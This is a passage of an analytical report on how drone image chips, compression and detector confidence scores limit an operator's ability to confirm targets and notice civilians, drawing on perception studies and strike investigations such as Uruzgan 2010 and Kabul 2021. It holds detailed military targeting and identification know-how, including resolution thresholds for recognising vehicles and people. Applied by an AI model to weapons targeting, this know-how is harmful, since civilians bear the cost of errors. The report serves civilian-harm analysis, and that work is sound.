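Imagery analysts use a separate scale for overhead pictures, which gives a rough check on Johnson's figure. IEEE's *National Imagery Interpretability Rating Scale (NIIRS)* lists what an analyst can make out at each ground resolved distance, the width on the ground of one line pair. Telling a warm tank from a warm armoured personnel carrier in an infrared image takes a ground resolved distance of 40 to 75 centimetres. Johnson's four line pairs across 2.3 metres are 57 centimetres each, in the middle of that range.

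The scale and Johnson's rule give different results for long, thin objects. On the scale, identifying a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile takes a resolution of 10 to 20 centimetres, or pixels of 5 to 10 centimetres. The launch tube is well over a metre long but less than 10 centimetres thick, so it would be only a pixel or two wide. Under Johnson's rule, the pixels would have to be about half a centimetre. Analysts can evidently learn a good deal from an object's length, which the rule does not take into account. On the same scale, making out a person's arms and legs in infrared also takes a resolution of 10 to 20 centimetres, which is far too coarse to show what the hands are doing.

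The figures are imprecise even for vehicles. Johnson's 6.4 line pairs had a spread of 1.5 either way, so the 18 centimetres could be anywhere from 15 to 23. The 90 per cent figure also depends on the curve used. Leachtenauer mentions a version with a fixed exponent of 1.73, which requires 3.56 times N50 instead of 1.75. The vehicle would then need about 46 pixels, and the ground sample distance would have to shrink from 10 centimetres to 5.

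Vollmerhausen and Jacobs call the criteria fundamentally flawed because they depend only on the finest bars an observer can see. Two cameras might show equally fine bars while one gives much better contrast in coarser detail. The criteria tend to underestimate performance for cameras that divide the scene into pixels and overestimate it for noisy pictures. The replacement metric adds up how far the target's contrast exceeds what the eye needs at every level of detail. It predicted test results better, but calculating it requires more than a pixel count.

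Some vehicles also take more detail to recognise than others. Leachtenauer analysed tests in which nine observers tried to name 12 military vehicles in progressively blurrier pictures. In visible-light images, they needed 18 line pairs to name the Soviet T-55 tank half the time. At 6.7 line pairs, they still named two American vehicles, the M109 howitzer and the M113 personnel carrier, well over half the time. Observers got 65 of 432 side views wrong, compared with 180 of 432 views from the front or rear. One of the pairs they confused most often was the M109 and the 2S3, a Soviet self-propelled howitzer of similar shape.

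Most of these pictures showed vehicles from near the ground, where the outline helps. From straight above, many vehicles look like rectangles, and the observer must rely on smaller details inside the outline, such as hatches or the edge of a cab. In an older study that Leachtenauer reviews, observers looking straight down needed about 30 scan lines across a tank and at least 45 across trucks and engineering vehicles. Forty-five lines across a truck 2.3 metres wide means pixels of about 5 centimetres, half the size in the worked example. Civilians drive trucks but almost never tanks, so trucks need more careful checking as well as a sharper picture.

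### A test with known answers

In all these experiments, unlike in target confirmation, the observer knows the possible answers. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs argue that every identification is a comparison, so how far away a soldier can identify a T-72 depends on what else it might be. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had T-72s, while Egypt, on the American side, had both Soviet T-62s and American M60s. A T-72 is much easier to tell from an M60 than from a T-62. When testers removed three of the most easily confused vehicles from a set of 12, observers identified the remaining nine from farther away.

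Recognition tests of this kind don't include combine harvesters, but an operator might see one in a chip from a farming district. Its shape could look more like a rocket launcher than like any truck the operator trained on, and the published percentages don't measure how often operators would make that mistake.

The US Army's night-vision laboratory later extended this kind of test to pictures of people. *New Target Acquisition Task for Contemporary Operating Environments*, by Boettcher, Leonard and colleagues, describes a test in which actors played nine parts in a grassy field in Maryland. Three were soldiers or marines, three were insurgents or militia, and three were civilians: a local inhabitant, a labourer and a reporter. The observers, mostly serving military personnel, first had to score 95 per cent on a practice test. They then saw blurred pictures of one actor at a time and chose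 which of the nine parts the actor was playing.

Boettcher and colleagues reported difficulty as V50, the image quality an observer needs to be right half the time after allowing for lucky guesses. V50 belongs to the newer metric and should not be converted into Johnson's line pairs. It was between 50 and 63 for still pictures, depending on the camera and the time of day, and between 11 and 24 for ten-second videos in which the actor turned through all four sides. Under matching conditions, a still needed roughly two to five times the image quality of a video, which in this model means moving the same camera to between a half and a fifth of the distance.

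Even the better result overstates how well observers could tell fighters from civilians in practice. Every insurgent in the test carried a rifle or a rocket launcher, and every civilian carried a tool, a walking stick or camera equipment. An observer could sort them by clothes and props. The test included no shepherd with a rifle to guard his animals and no fighter walking home unarmed. An observer could misidentify either one even in a perfectly sharp picture. The cameras also stood at ground level, where faces, uniforms and weapons are far easier to see than from above.

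The objects people carry can be hard to tell apart. The reporter carried a camera on his shoulder, and the insurgents carried rocket launchers in the same position. Krapels, Driggers and colleagues tested 12 hand-held objects at eight resolutions in *Handheld threat object identification performance of 2D visible imagery* (2005). They chose weapons and harmless objects that people could mistake for them, such as a grenade and a mobile phone. Moyer, Hixson and colleagues (2006), in *Probability of identification of small hand-held objects for electro-optic forward-looking infrared systems*, measured 50 per cent criteria for such objects from 12 angles, so that designers could predict the range of infrared cameras without relying on criteria for tanks. The observers in these studies were looking at the object itself, but in a chip of a whole person taken from a drone, the object might be three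 pixels long.

### When a slightly smaller crop ruins the picture

People can recognise a lot from very few pixels if the picture shows a whole scene. In *How many pixels make an image?*, Torralba (2009) showed observers colour photographs reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, about the size of a computer icon. The observers could still identify the kind of scene, and they named four or five of its objects with 80 per cent accuracy.

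The observers could not recognise some of those objects when they saw them alone, so they must have been using the rest of the scene to identify them, reasoning, for example, that a blob on a road is probably a car. That kind of inference works well for ordinary things in ordinary places, but target confirmation is often about an exception, such as an ambulance in a column of army trucks. A chip cropped tightly around an object also gives the operator much less of the scene to infer from. For both reasons, a chip of 32 by 32 pixels may not be enough to confirm a target.

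Surroundings do not always help. *Motion Parallax Improves Object Recognition in the Presence of Clutter* describes an online experiment with 70 people that simulated the vision of someone with an artificial retina. The median recognition rate for objects on a plain background fell from 100 per cent at 480 by 480 pixels to 50 per cent at 20 by 20. A little background clutter lowered this to 30 per cent, and more clutter lowered it to 10 per cent. Leachtenauer found that erasing the background from clearer pictures of military vehicles left the number of errors about the same.

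How the software draws the box around an object can matter as much as how many pixels the chip has. In *Atoms Of Recognition In Human And Computer Vision*, Ullman, Assif and colleagues looked for the smallest piece of a picture that people can still recognise. They cut ten greyscale images, each of a different kind of object, into patches. If more than half the viewers recognised a patch, the researchers made five reduced versions of it, each cropped slightly or at a slightly lower resolution, and showed those to new people. They stopped at patches that people could recognise but whose five reduced versions all fell below 50 per cent. About 14,000 people viewed 3,553 patches online, with no time limit. Each person saw only one patch from each image, so nobody could recognise a patch from having seen a bigger one.

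Recognition dropped abruptly, by an average of 57 percentage points between a minimal patch and the least recognised of its five versions. Trimming a sliver from one edge could turn an image most people recognised into one hardly anyone did.

A detector's box can shift a little from frame to frame, as it did around Venkat and Anjali's parked vehicles. This would hardly matter for a vehicle 80 pixels wide, because a large picture holds plenty of other clues. But when a vehicle is near the limit of recognition, whether the operator can confirm it may depend on which frame the software happened to crop. A margin of extra pixels around the box would reduce this risk and add little data.

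Ullman and colleagues ran the same patches through several recognition programs. The programs were worse than people at recognising the minimal patches, but their performance fell much less when a patch shrank further. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* gives the drop as 0.71 for people and 0.14 for the programs, on a scale where 1 is a fall from everyone recognising the patch to no one recognising it. *Human-AI Divergence in Ego-centric Action Recognition under Spatial and Spatiotemporal Manipulations* (2026) also describes the decline as sharp for people and gradual for AI models.

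Those figures are not a clean comparison, because the researchers chose the patches by finding where people failed, which made a steep drop for people almost certain. In a follow-up study described in *Five points*, researchers searched for patches where a program fails and found fragile ones there too. The safer conclusion is that people and software fail on different pictures, so a detector may keep the same label on a chip that the operator can no longer recognise.

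### What ordinary compression removes

The pixel counts so far don't account for compression, which changes the pixels sent over a slow link. JPEG, the most common format for still photographs, separates brightness from colour and usually stores the colour at lower resolution. It then divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 standard patterns, from an even grey to a fine chequerboard. To save space, it rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of some step. If the step is 20, a strength of 31 becomes 40 and a strength of 9 becomes 0, which takes almost no space to send.

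Encoders round the finer patterns more coarsely, because people rarely notice the loss in ordinary photographs. Faint, fine detail therefore disappears first. Heavy compression may erase a rifle held against dark clothing, while a white truck on dark tarmac will remain visible. At high compression, the blocks also show as squares, and false ripples appear around sharp edges. A vehicle 13 pixels wide spans only two or three blocks, so the joins between them can look like part of the vehicle.

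Video compression adds another kind of loss. The encoder sends a complete picture only occasionally. For the frames in between, it sends instructions for moving patches of earlier frames, plus corrections for the remaining errors. When capacity is short, it rounds away small corrections, so an arm that has just been raised may still appear lowered for several frames. A chip cropped from compressed video and saved as a JPEG has both kinds of loss.

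An encoder also doesn't separate important pixels from unimportant ones. *Diff-ICMH* (2025), which presents a compression method for both people and machines, criticises conventional methods for reducing the error in all pixels indiscriminately, which sacrifices the picture's meaning. Suppose a 64 by 64 pixel chip shows a man with a rifle, at 5 centimetres per pixel. The rifle is about 18 pixels long and one wide, less than half a per cent of the chip. An encoder could blur it into the background and still have a very low average error.

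Enlarging the chip on the operator's screen does not restore the lost detail. Ullman and colleagues enlarged every patch to 100 by 100 pixels using standard interpolation, which blends neighbouring pixels smoothly without adding or losing information. Enlargement helps when the picture is too small for the eye. Leachtenauer concludes that each line of detail must cover one to two minutes of arc, where a minute is a sixtieth of a degree. For someone sitting 60 centimetres from the screen, a vehicle 22 pixels wide should therefore measure at least 4 to 8 millimetres, but enlarging it much further only makes the blur easier to see.

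### Detail that the camera never recorded

Newer methods replace the blur with something that looks sharp. In learned compression, one neural network turns the picture into a short code and another rebuilds a picture from it. *CADC* (2026) notes that at very low data rates, even the best of these networks produce blurred pictures if they are trained mainly to match the original pixels. Generative compression avoids the blur by using the kind of model that creates pictures from written prompts. Such a model has learned what brickwork, foliage and cars usually look like, and it fills in texture that fits the code.

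A picture reconstructed by a generative decoder can look realistic and still be wrong. *Rethinking Generative Image Compression at Extremely Low Bitrates* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which the sender transmits nothing. The decoder could still produce a perfectly realistic photograph, but it would have no connection with the scene in front of the camera. At very low data rates, more of the picture must come from the model and less from the camera, and the viewer cannot judge from the picture's realism how much the model supplied.

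Existing methods did even worse when the researchers ran them below their usual data rates. They bent recognisable objects into implausible shapes, lost important ones, and abruptly changed the meaning of the scene. An operator who saw a bent truck would know that something had gone wrong, but if a person were missing, the operator would see only empty road.

Speech compression research has found the same problem. *From Hallucination to Articulation* (2026) describes decoders that produce a clear but incorrect speech sound when they have too little data, where an older system would have produced noise. Listeners know not to trust noise, and the squares and ripples in an over-compressed JPEG similarly show the operator roughly how bad the picture is.

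Some of these methods also use words to guide the reconstruction, which is a particular problem for target confirmation. The CADC decoder first rebuilds a rough picture, then has another AI model write a caption to guide the final version. The caption is written at the receiver, so no extra data needs to be sent. *Diff-ICMH* also uses descriptive tags as guidance. If the captioning model mistook a blurred man with a spade for a man with a rifle, the decoder could draw a clear rifle that was not in the original image.

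A designer using generative compression might be tempted to guide it with the onboard detector's label, since the drone sends the label anyway. A chip labelled "tank" would then look more like a tank, and an operator who compared the picture with the label would find that they agreed. Designers will be most tempted to do this on the slowest links, because ordinary compression looks worst there. It is not publicly known whether any armed drone compresses its image chips with a generative method.

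## What is lost about civilians, surroundings and time

Even a sharp image chip shows only a small patch of ground at one instant. The crop cuts off the people and buildings around the object, and a still picture doesn't show movement or what happened earlier. The scene also keeps changing while the operator decides and the weapon flies. Fixing one of these problems does little to fix the others, because a wider crop can still be two minutes old and a short clip can still leave out everything more than a few metres from the object.

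### Nineteen metres of ground

If a drone cuts a square chip 192 pixels wide from an image with a ground sample distance of 10 centimetres per pixel, the chip covers 19.2 metres of ground in each direction, or about 370 square metres. With a seven-metre truck in the middle, the chip shows about six metres beyond each bumper. The operator could see the driver standing by his door, but not a queue outside the bakery across the road.

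An operator who wants to know about everyone within 50 metres of the truck needs to see about 7,850 square metres. The chip shows less than 5 per cent of that, so an empty chip should hardly change the operator's mind. Suppose the operator knows the district and thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that one bystander is somewhere in the circle. If the bystander could be anywhere in it, there is a 95.3 per cent chance that the chip would miss them. Seeing nobody in the chip then lowers the 60 per cent only to

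0.6 × 0.953 ÷ (0.6 × 0.953 + 0.4) = 59 per cent.

People gather around vehicles, so this example is a little harsh. But even if the bystander had a 50 per cent chance of being in the chip's frame, an empty chip would lower the figure only to 43 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that the operator can see everyone inside those borders. At this scale, a person seen from straight above is about three pixels wide. Johnson's rule would give an 82 per cent chance of noticing someone that size on open ground and a 5 per cent chance of recognising what kind of person they are. Both figures apply a rule for vehicles to people, and the first is probably too high because observers in detection tests could zoom in.

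Many people are hidden from above by trees, awnings or roofs. Khan (2021) analysed the Pentagon's confidential assessments of 1,311 reports of civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria for the New York Times, and visited many of the sites. In June 2016, a strike on a man riding a motorcycle near Mosul University also killed five civilians. One was in a courtyard full of trees, another at a fruit stall under a blue tarpaulin, and a third under the awning of an ice cream shop. The other two, a father and daughter, were sitting in a car. An overhead camera could easily have missed all five, whatever the size of the picture.

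The onboard detector may not make up for these losses, even if its settings do not filter people out. Developers train a detector on pictures with boxes drawn around the objects it should find, and everything outside the boxes counts as background. If they box only vehicles, the detector learns to treat pedestrians as background, like tarmac. The operator therefore needs to know which categories the software looks for before drawing conclusions from a report that lists no people.

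Developers could also use detectors to look for civilians. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2021) proposes software that monitors the area around a target and sends an alert when more people appear, because forces fixated on the target might miss them. On a weak link, such an alert would take far fewer bits than a picture.

### How surroundings help people recognise objects

Cropping also makes the object itself harder to recognise, especially when it is small. Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019) measured this in *Putting visual object recognition in context*, which reports ten online experiments with 80 people each. They used 2,259 everyday photographs containing objects from 55 categories. A box marked where the object would appear. The picture then flashed, usually for a fifth of a second, and the viewer typed one word naming the object.

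When the researchers removed everything outside the box, viewers named 14 per cent of the smallest objects (16 to 32 pixels) and 67 per cent of the largest (224 to 288 pixels). Restoring the whole photograph multiplied accuracy by 4.7 for the smallest objects, to about 66 per cent, and by 1.1 for the largest, to about 74 per cent. Seeing the surroundings therefore removed most of the difference in accuracy between the smallest and largest objects.

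A truck in the 192-pixel chip would measure about 25 by 70 pixels, towards the small end of that range, but the ground around it would fill about 20 times the truck's area. That can be enough context for the operator to identify the truck, but the chip can still leave out nearly everyone the explosion could hurt.

Zhang and colleagues blurred the surroundings by increasing amounts, and accuracy stayed the same up to a blur of 8 pixels (the standard deviation of the smoothing). At 32 pixels, the surroundings no longer improved accuracy. For medium-sized objects, blurring the object reduced accuracy more than blurring everything else, even though it affected far fewer pixels. A sharp chip on a coarse background, as in the clipping service of 1996, is therefore probably an efficient format for recognising a truck. But at 10 centimetres per pixel, an 8-pixel blur spreads every point over more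 than a metre, which would make anyone standing in the background impossible to see.

Viewers correctly named fewer objects when researchers pasted them into photographs of the wrong kind of scene than when the objects appeared alone. Cutting a photograph into 16 or 64 pieces and shuffling them also reduced accuracy. An operator might similarly struggle to recognise a rocket launcher in a farmyard.

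Recognition software also relies on surroundings, as Zhang and colleagues note, and makes mistakes when the surroundings are unusual. An onboard detector usually processes much more of the frame than it sends. It may label a faint shape "truck" partly because the shape is on a road, then crop out the road.

These percentages should not be applied directly to drone operators, who are trained, view images from above and have more than a fifth of a second to look at them. The pattern is more likely than the exact percentages to hold for operators, because a small object gives any viewer less detail to identify it by.

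### Behaviour, direction and history

The position and speed fields in a detection report can show whether a truck is moving, but not what the people around it are doing.

In November 2015, American forces in Ramadi, Iraq, watched a man drag an "unknown heavy object" into a building they believed Islamic State fighters were using, and then bombed it. The object was a child, and according to Khan, analysts concluded that it was a small person after reviewing 17 minutes of grainy footage on a 62-inch screen. The first viewers made the mistake even with video, but the reviewers could find it because they had many frames to compare. They would have had much less chance of telling a child from a sack in a single frame.

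Movement can also mislead. *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large-Scale Combat Operations* (Lewis, Verleysen and colleagues, 2024) describes an Apache helicopter crew who saw two people digging by a wall and called it "suspicious digging". The crew attacked, and the two turned out to be civilians repairing a footpath. A still would have shown two people with tools, and the video also showed that they were digging, but it didn't show the reason.

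Analysts often try to work out why people are doing something by watching a place or person for days. They want to learn the pattern of life, meaning who comes and goes, when, and whom they meet. A detection report has only a few earlier positions, which can't show that the same van delivers bread every morning.

Even continuous surveillance has gaps. In another of Lewis and colleagues' cases, two Taliban fighters ran into a building, and moments later two people ran out. The aircraft fired on the two people, who were a mother and her child the fighters had forced outside. Tracking software could make the same mistake by joining the two pairs into one track, and an operator who received a single chip of two running figures could not notice the error.

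### How quickly a picture goes out of date

People walk at about 1.4 metres per second. Someone just outside the 192-pixel chip could reach the truck at its centre in about 7 seconds and could walk 84 metres in a minute. The table also gives distances for a car at 30 kilometres per hour.

| Age of the picture | Person walking | Car at 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 10 m | 58 m |
| 21 seconds | 29 m | 175 m |
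| 1 minute | 84 m | 500 m |
| 5 minutes | 420 m | 2.5 km |

If a weapon is dangerous to anyone within 20 metres and lands a minute after the picture was taken, a person who was 104 metres from the target at that moment could have walked the 84 metres to the edge of the danger area. The operator would need to see a circle of about 34,000 square metres to rule this out, even counting only people on foot, and the chip shows about 1 per cent of that area.

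A minute is a reasonable estimate of the delay. Sending the report may take only a few seconds, but the operator may want to consult someone before deciding, and even a missile fired from a drone already overhead may take about 20 seconds to hit.

Khan found that in more than half of the 216 cases in which the Pentagon accepted that it had probably harmed civilians, someone had entered the target area after the weapon's release. Usually only one or two people died this way, so these deaths made up 10 per cent of acknowledged civilian casualties. The crews generally had live video, but it often showed the person too late. With detection reports, someone can walk in unseen from the moment the camera takes the picture, well before the weapon's release.

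Still images can also show that civilians use a place but mislead analysts about when they will be there. In the week before a strike on a hospital in Mosul in February 2017, analysts examined still images of children "interacting" with the building. They decided that attacking at night would avoid harming the children. The strike killed four civilians and injured six.

### Uruzgan, 2010

Live video shows more context than an image chip, but that context protects civilians only if someone notices it and acts on it. In two American strikes that investigators examined, drone crews watched the victims for hours and still mistook them for enemies.

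On 21 February 2010, US special forces were in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, to capture a man responsible for a network that planted roadside bombs. They intercepted a message telling fighters to join together, hide their weapons and wait for daylight. The crew of a Predator drone then saw three vehicles heading south and decided they probably carried the fighters. The vehicles turned west and kept driving away from the soldiers, and the drone followed them through the morning. Attack helicopters eventually fired on them.

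The vehicles were carrying more than 30 civilians. The strike killed up to 23 people and injured 12, according to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010); Lewis and colleagues put the death toll at 27.

Imagery analysts in Florida, watching the same video as the drone crew in Nevada, saw at least one child in the convoy. They told the crew, but the information did not reach the commander on the ground. He also did not know that the vehicles were driving away. The crew had described them as "flanking" his position, though no road would have let them circle back. The investigation found that the crew had "ignored or downplayed" information suggesting that the convoy was not an attacking force, and that their reporting was "inaccurate and unprofessional", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian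 deaths* (2010).

Picture quality probably contributed as well. In its report *Drone, Inc*, the campaign group CorpWatch puts the early Predator camera at 5 on the video version of the scale that imagery analysts use, and the level needed to tell a man from a woman or child at 8. The report also reproduces parts of the radio and chat transcript. Before the attack, the count was 21 males and no females. Afterwards, the crews saw women in brightly coloured clothes, and someone suggested that the women and children had stayed in the vehicles at every stop.

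A detection report would have had a correct label for each vehicle and a chip with nobody visible inside it, with no sign of the child. But if the ground commander had been sent the vehicles' position and velocity directly, he could have seen that they were leaving. The video had shown this for hours, but he depended on others to watch and describe it.

### Kabul, 2021

The drone crews in Kabul on 29 August 2021 had plenty of cameras and time. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and many Afghans at the airport, and intelligence reports warned of another attack involving a white Toyota Corolla. As many as six Reaper drones were watching a compound that the Americans linked to the Islamic State's Afghan branch when a white Corolla arrived at 8:52 a.m. The crews followed the car for eight hours, according to a U.S. Central Command briefing (2021), and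 destroyed it with a missile at 4:53 p.m., two minutes after it reached a courtyard.

The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The missile killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The team directing the strike had reported two adult men at the scene, one in the car and one beside it.

*Newly declassified video shows US killing of 10 civilians in drone strike* (Savage, Schmitt and colleagues, 2022) describes about 25 minutes of footage from two of the drones. The angle of the sharper camera showed little of the courtyard, and the camera with the better angle had a blurrier picture. Both filmed from above, which makes it hard to judge height and therefore to recognise a child. About two and a half minutes before the explosion, a short figure in white appears briefly beside a taller one in black.

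The Air Force's Inspector General, who investigated the strike, said evidence of a child was visible two minutes before the launch but was "100 per cent not obvious; you have to be looking for it", the NZ Herald reported. Margulies (2023), in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, notes that the Inspector General also said the lack of high-resolution video contributed to the mistake. Better cameras might have made the child easier to see, but they would not necessarily have corrected the belief that the driver was a bomber.

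That belief came from the eight hours of watching. The crews interpreted ordinary errands as preparations for an attack. They mistook a laptop bag for explosives because the airport bomber had carried a black backpack, and they mistook what were most likely water containers for bombs. The public summary, the Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), attributes the strike to execution errors combined with confirmation bias (favouring evidence that fits what one already believes) and communication breakdowns.

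More history therefore gave the crews more to misread, but it also contained evidence that could have cleared Ahmadi, who spent several hours of the day at his employer's premises. The US Agency for International Development, which funded the organisation, knew these places well, but nobody involved in the strike did. A chip would have left out both the misleading errands and the evidence of his innocence, and shown only a white Corolla that matched the description in the intelligence reports.

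### Looking through a soda straw

Operators call the view from a zoomed-in drone camera a "soda straw". According to CorpWatch, the older Predator camera produced a picture of 512 by 480 pixels and could zoom in far enough to read a number plate, but then showed little else. Its picture would be 51 metres wide at 10 centimetres per pixel, and 19 metres wide, the same as the chip, at just under 4 centimetres per pixel. Newer cameras have many more pixels, but their operators must still choose between detail and width.

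Forces watching a target under pressure tend to choose detail over a wider view. In February 2017, American forces attacked an important target at a funeral in Mosul and injured two civilians. They had two aircraft watching, but used both to zoom in on the target. According to Khan, the review suggested that another aircraft could have given a wider view.

Live surveillance before a strike can also be very short. Khan found checks for civilians that lasted as little as 11 seconds. Before one strike in Tabqa, Syria, the footage was a minute long, and before another it was less than two minutes. These and two other strikes there killed at least ten civilians in March 2017. A detection report should therefore sometimes be compared with a hurried look through a camera with a narrow field of view, rather than with eight hours of surveillance by six drones. Compared with an 11-second scan, an image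 chip loses less information, though the operator still can't move the camera.

### Mistaken for fighters, or never noticed

Civilians usually die because attackers mistake them for enemies or because they are near a real enemy when the weapon lands, according to Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis' *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), a study for the US Joint Staff. Misidentification was the main cause in Afghanistan, according to the study. It often happened when troops believed they were defending themselves against someone behaving suspiciously.

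Khan found a different pattern in Iraq and Syria. The table compares the 216 cases the Pentagon judged credible with the sites the New York Times visited.

| Cause | Pentagon's credible cases | Incidents at visited sites | Casualties at visited sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers mistook civilians for enemies | 4% | 17% | Nearly a third |
| Attackers failed to detect civilians | About a fifth | 37% | Nearly three quarters |

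The two causes overlap, because a crew can mistake one family for fighters and not know about another in the same house. The visited sites are also not a random sample, because Khan could find the exact spot and speak to survivors or witnesses in only 35 of the credible cases. But the gap between the two sets of figures is large. Military investigators visited the site in just one of the 1,311 assessments and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two, so they often relied on the same kind of overhead video that had missed the civilians.

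The difference from Afghanistan may be due to the kind of fighting. Bombing buildings in a crowded city endangers the people indoors. In July 2016, American forces bombed what they believed were staging areas for 85 Islamic State fighters in the Syrian hamlet of Tokhar. Khan found that the strikes killed more than 120 villagers, who had been gathering in four houses every night to shelter from the battle. Residents said drones had been overhead for weeks.

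A chip can help an operator catch some misidentifications, such as a tractor labelled as a tank. It helps much less when the attackers recognise the object but misunderstand what it is used for. In 2015, an American gunship crew looking for a "T-shaped" building in Kunduz, Afghanistan, attacked a T-shaped hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières, 400 metres from the intended target, and killed 42 people. The hospital was on a list of protected sites, which the crew did not have. Software that matches pictures to written descriptions could choose the same building, and an operator checking the chip would see that it was T-shaped, as described.

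An image chip is even less useful for finding civilians whom nobody has noticed, because it gives the operator less of the scene to search. Lewis and colleagues warn that seeing no activity outside a building for minutes or even hours does not show that it is empty. In Afghanistan, women and children were especially likely to be inside. A 2011 order directed international forces there to assume that civilians were present "unless we can establish otherwise". An image chip can't establish that a house is free of civilians, and it can rarely do so for a street.

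The danger may also reach much farther than the attackers expect. A 2015 strike on a car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, set off explosives there, and the visible shock wave travelled more than 230 metres. As many as 70 people died, many of them from displaced families living in nearby buildings. Secondary explosions of this kind caused nearly a third of the civilian casualties that the US military acknowledged. An image cropped tightly around a target that might contain explosives leaves out most of the people at risk.

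Nearly all this evidence comes from wars against fighters without uniforms, as Lewis and colleagues acknowledge. A tank in an open field is easier to identify than these fighters and less likely to have families around it, so an image chip leaves out less important information. The same tank parked between apartment blocks is no harder to label, but the operator needs to know far more about its surroundings.

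### What live video adds

With live video, the operator can put off the decision and keep watching. US forces in Afghanistan called this tactical patience, and the Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis study recommends it for avoiding misidentification when there is time. It is also one way to meet the legal duty to verify a target. With a single chip, the image gets older as the operator waits, so waiting helps only if the drone can send another picture, a wider crop or a short burst of video.

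Operators watching live video can also call off an attack that has already begun. Before a strike on an Islamic State mortar in Mosul in March 2017, they twice stopped the release of a weapon because civilians had appeared in the video, which probably saved those civilians. On the next attempt, shrapnel killed a man pushing a cart down the road.

Crews using laser-guided bombs could redirect them after release. They chose an empty spot near the target in advance and, if someone walked into view while the bomb was falling, steered it there instead, a procedure they called "Shift Cold". Lewis and colleagues point out that a GPS-guided bomb could have had a second aim point for the same purpose, but the Pentagon never bought such a bomb. Either method depends on someone seeing the target area in the last seconds of the bomb's fall, when an image chip is already out of date.

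Live video also gives several people a chance to notice something that the detector has no label for and nobody thought to ask about. In Uruzgan, an analyst in Florida saw the child. In Kabul, the short figure appeared in the courtyard about two minutes before the drone probably fired its missile. The strike team missed it but had time to see it and stop the strike. A chip taken as the car turned into the street would not have shown the courtyard.

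## What the label and confidence score tell the operator

An operator can safely read "tank, 0.9" as a 90 per cent chance of a tank only if someone has checked the detector's scores against known answers in similar conditions. The object must also belong to one of the categories the detector was trained to recognise.

### How a detector arrives at 0.9

Most modern detectors are neural networks, programs with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers. During training, developers change these numbers until the output matches people's own boxes and labels as closely as possible. For each possible object in a new picture, the network computes a raw number z for each category. A formula then squeezes z into the range from 0 to 1, commonly

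score = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

A raw number of 0 becomes a confidence score of 0.5, 2.2 becomes 0.9 and 4.6 becomes 0.99. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) reports that detectors usually produce about a thousand candidates per image. The software discards those that score below a threshold.

The formula only makes the confidence score look like a probability. Training rewards the network for giving high scores to correct answers on the training pictures, and it may give equally high scores to wrong answers on other pictures.

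Some detectors use a formula that makes the scores for all categories add up to 1. *Definitions and Performance Measures* allows a score of 0.8 for "tank" to count as a probability estimate under that condition, but adds that such estimates often assume all categories are equally common. Suppose a detector that makes this assumption gives a vehicle 0.8 for tank, 0.1 for truck and 0.1 for armoured personnel carrier. On a supply road where 98 vehicles in 100 are trucks, one is a tank and one is a carrier, the chance that it is a tank is

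0.8 × 0.01 ÷ (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.01) = 7.5 per cent.

### Checking scores against answers

A detector is well calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection*, give the plain version: of 100 detections with a score of 0.9, 90 should be correct. To test this, researchers run the detector on labelled pictures and sort its detections into bins by score. In each bin they compare the average score with the share of correct detections. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of detections in each bin:

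error = Σ (n / N) × |share correct − average score|

Here n is the number of detections in a bin and N the total.

Suppose a detector makes 100 detections that score about 0.9, of which 70 are right, and 300 that score about 0.6, of which 180 are right. Scores in the second bin match its accuracy, so the average calibration error is 100/400 × 0.20 = 0.05. This average understates the error in the first bin, where scores are 20 percentage points too high and an operator is most likely to approve attacks. Detectors also produce many detections with scores near zero, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out, and these can lower the average further. If the test included another 3,600 of them and nearly all were wrong, as their scores imply, the average would fall to about 0.005 without any change in the first bin.

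Küppers and colleagues found that calibration also varied within the picture. For one detector they tested on everyday photographs, the calibration error grew towards the image's edges and varied with the size of the box. A single calibration figure for the whole detector does not show this variation. It also leaves out every object the detector missed, since a missed object has no score, so a perfectly calibrated detector could still overlook most of the people in a street.

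The result also depends on what the testers count as correct. They usually require the detector's box and the true box to have an overlap of at least 0.5, measured as their shared area divided by the total area they cover. *Correctness Metric Matters* (Zhang and Su, 2026) shows why this works badly for people in infrared drone images. If a person's box is 4 pixels wide and 12 high, a same-sized box that is off by two pixels horizontally and one vertically has an overlap of only 0.30. Testers would count it as an error, though an operator would see a box on a person.

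Zhang and Su found that a common training method for improving calibration made it worse on these images. The method lowered the scores of detections with too little overlap, including many that were visibly on target. An operator would not see any of those people whose scores fell below the drone's reporting threshold.

### Why the numbers change in a new place

Developers can correct a detector's scores after training. If detections that score 0.9 are right only 70 per cent of the time, the software can display 0.7 instead. But this works only for pictures like those used for the correction. According to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a detector in new conditions may become overconfident or underconfident, and the error can differ by category, size and region. Without labelled pictures from the new place, developers cannot easily tell which has happened.

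Calibration error can be much larger on images from a new source. In one test in *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), a network trained on two collections of digit images had more than ten times the calibration error on a third. The network classified one digit at a time, which is far easier than finding a vehicle in an aerial image.

Surroundings are one reason a confidence score can be unreliable. Zhang and Su put the same picture of a person on different infrared backgrounds, and the detector's confidence changed. Sun-warmed pavement can resemble a person at low resolution, so a score that was reliable over cool grass may be misleading over a town in the afternoon.

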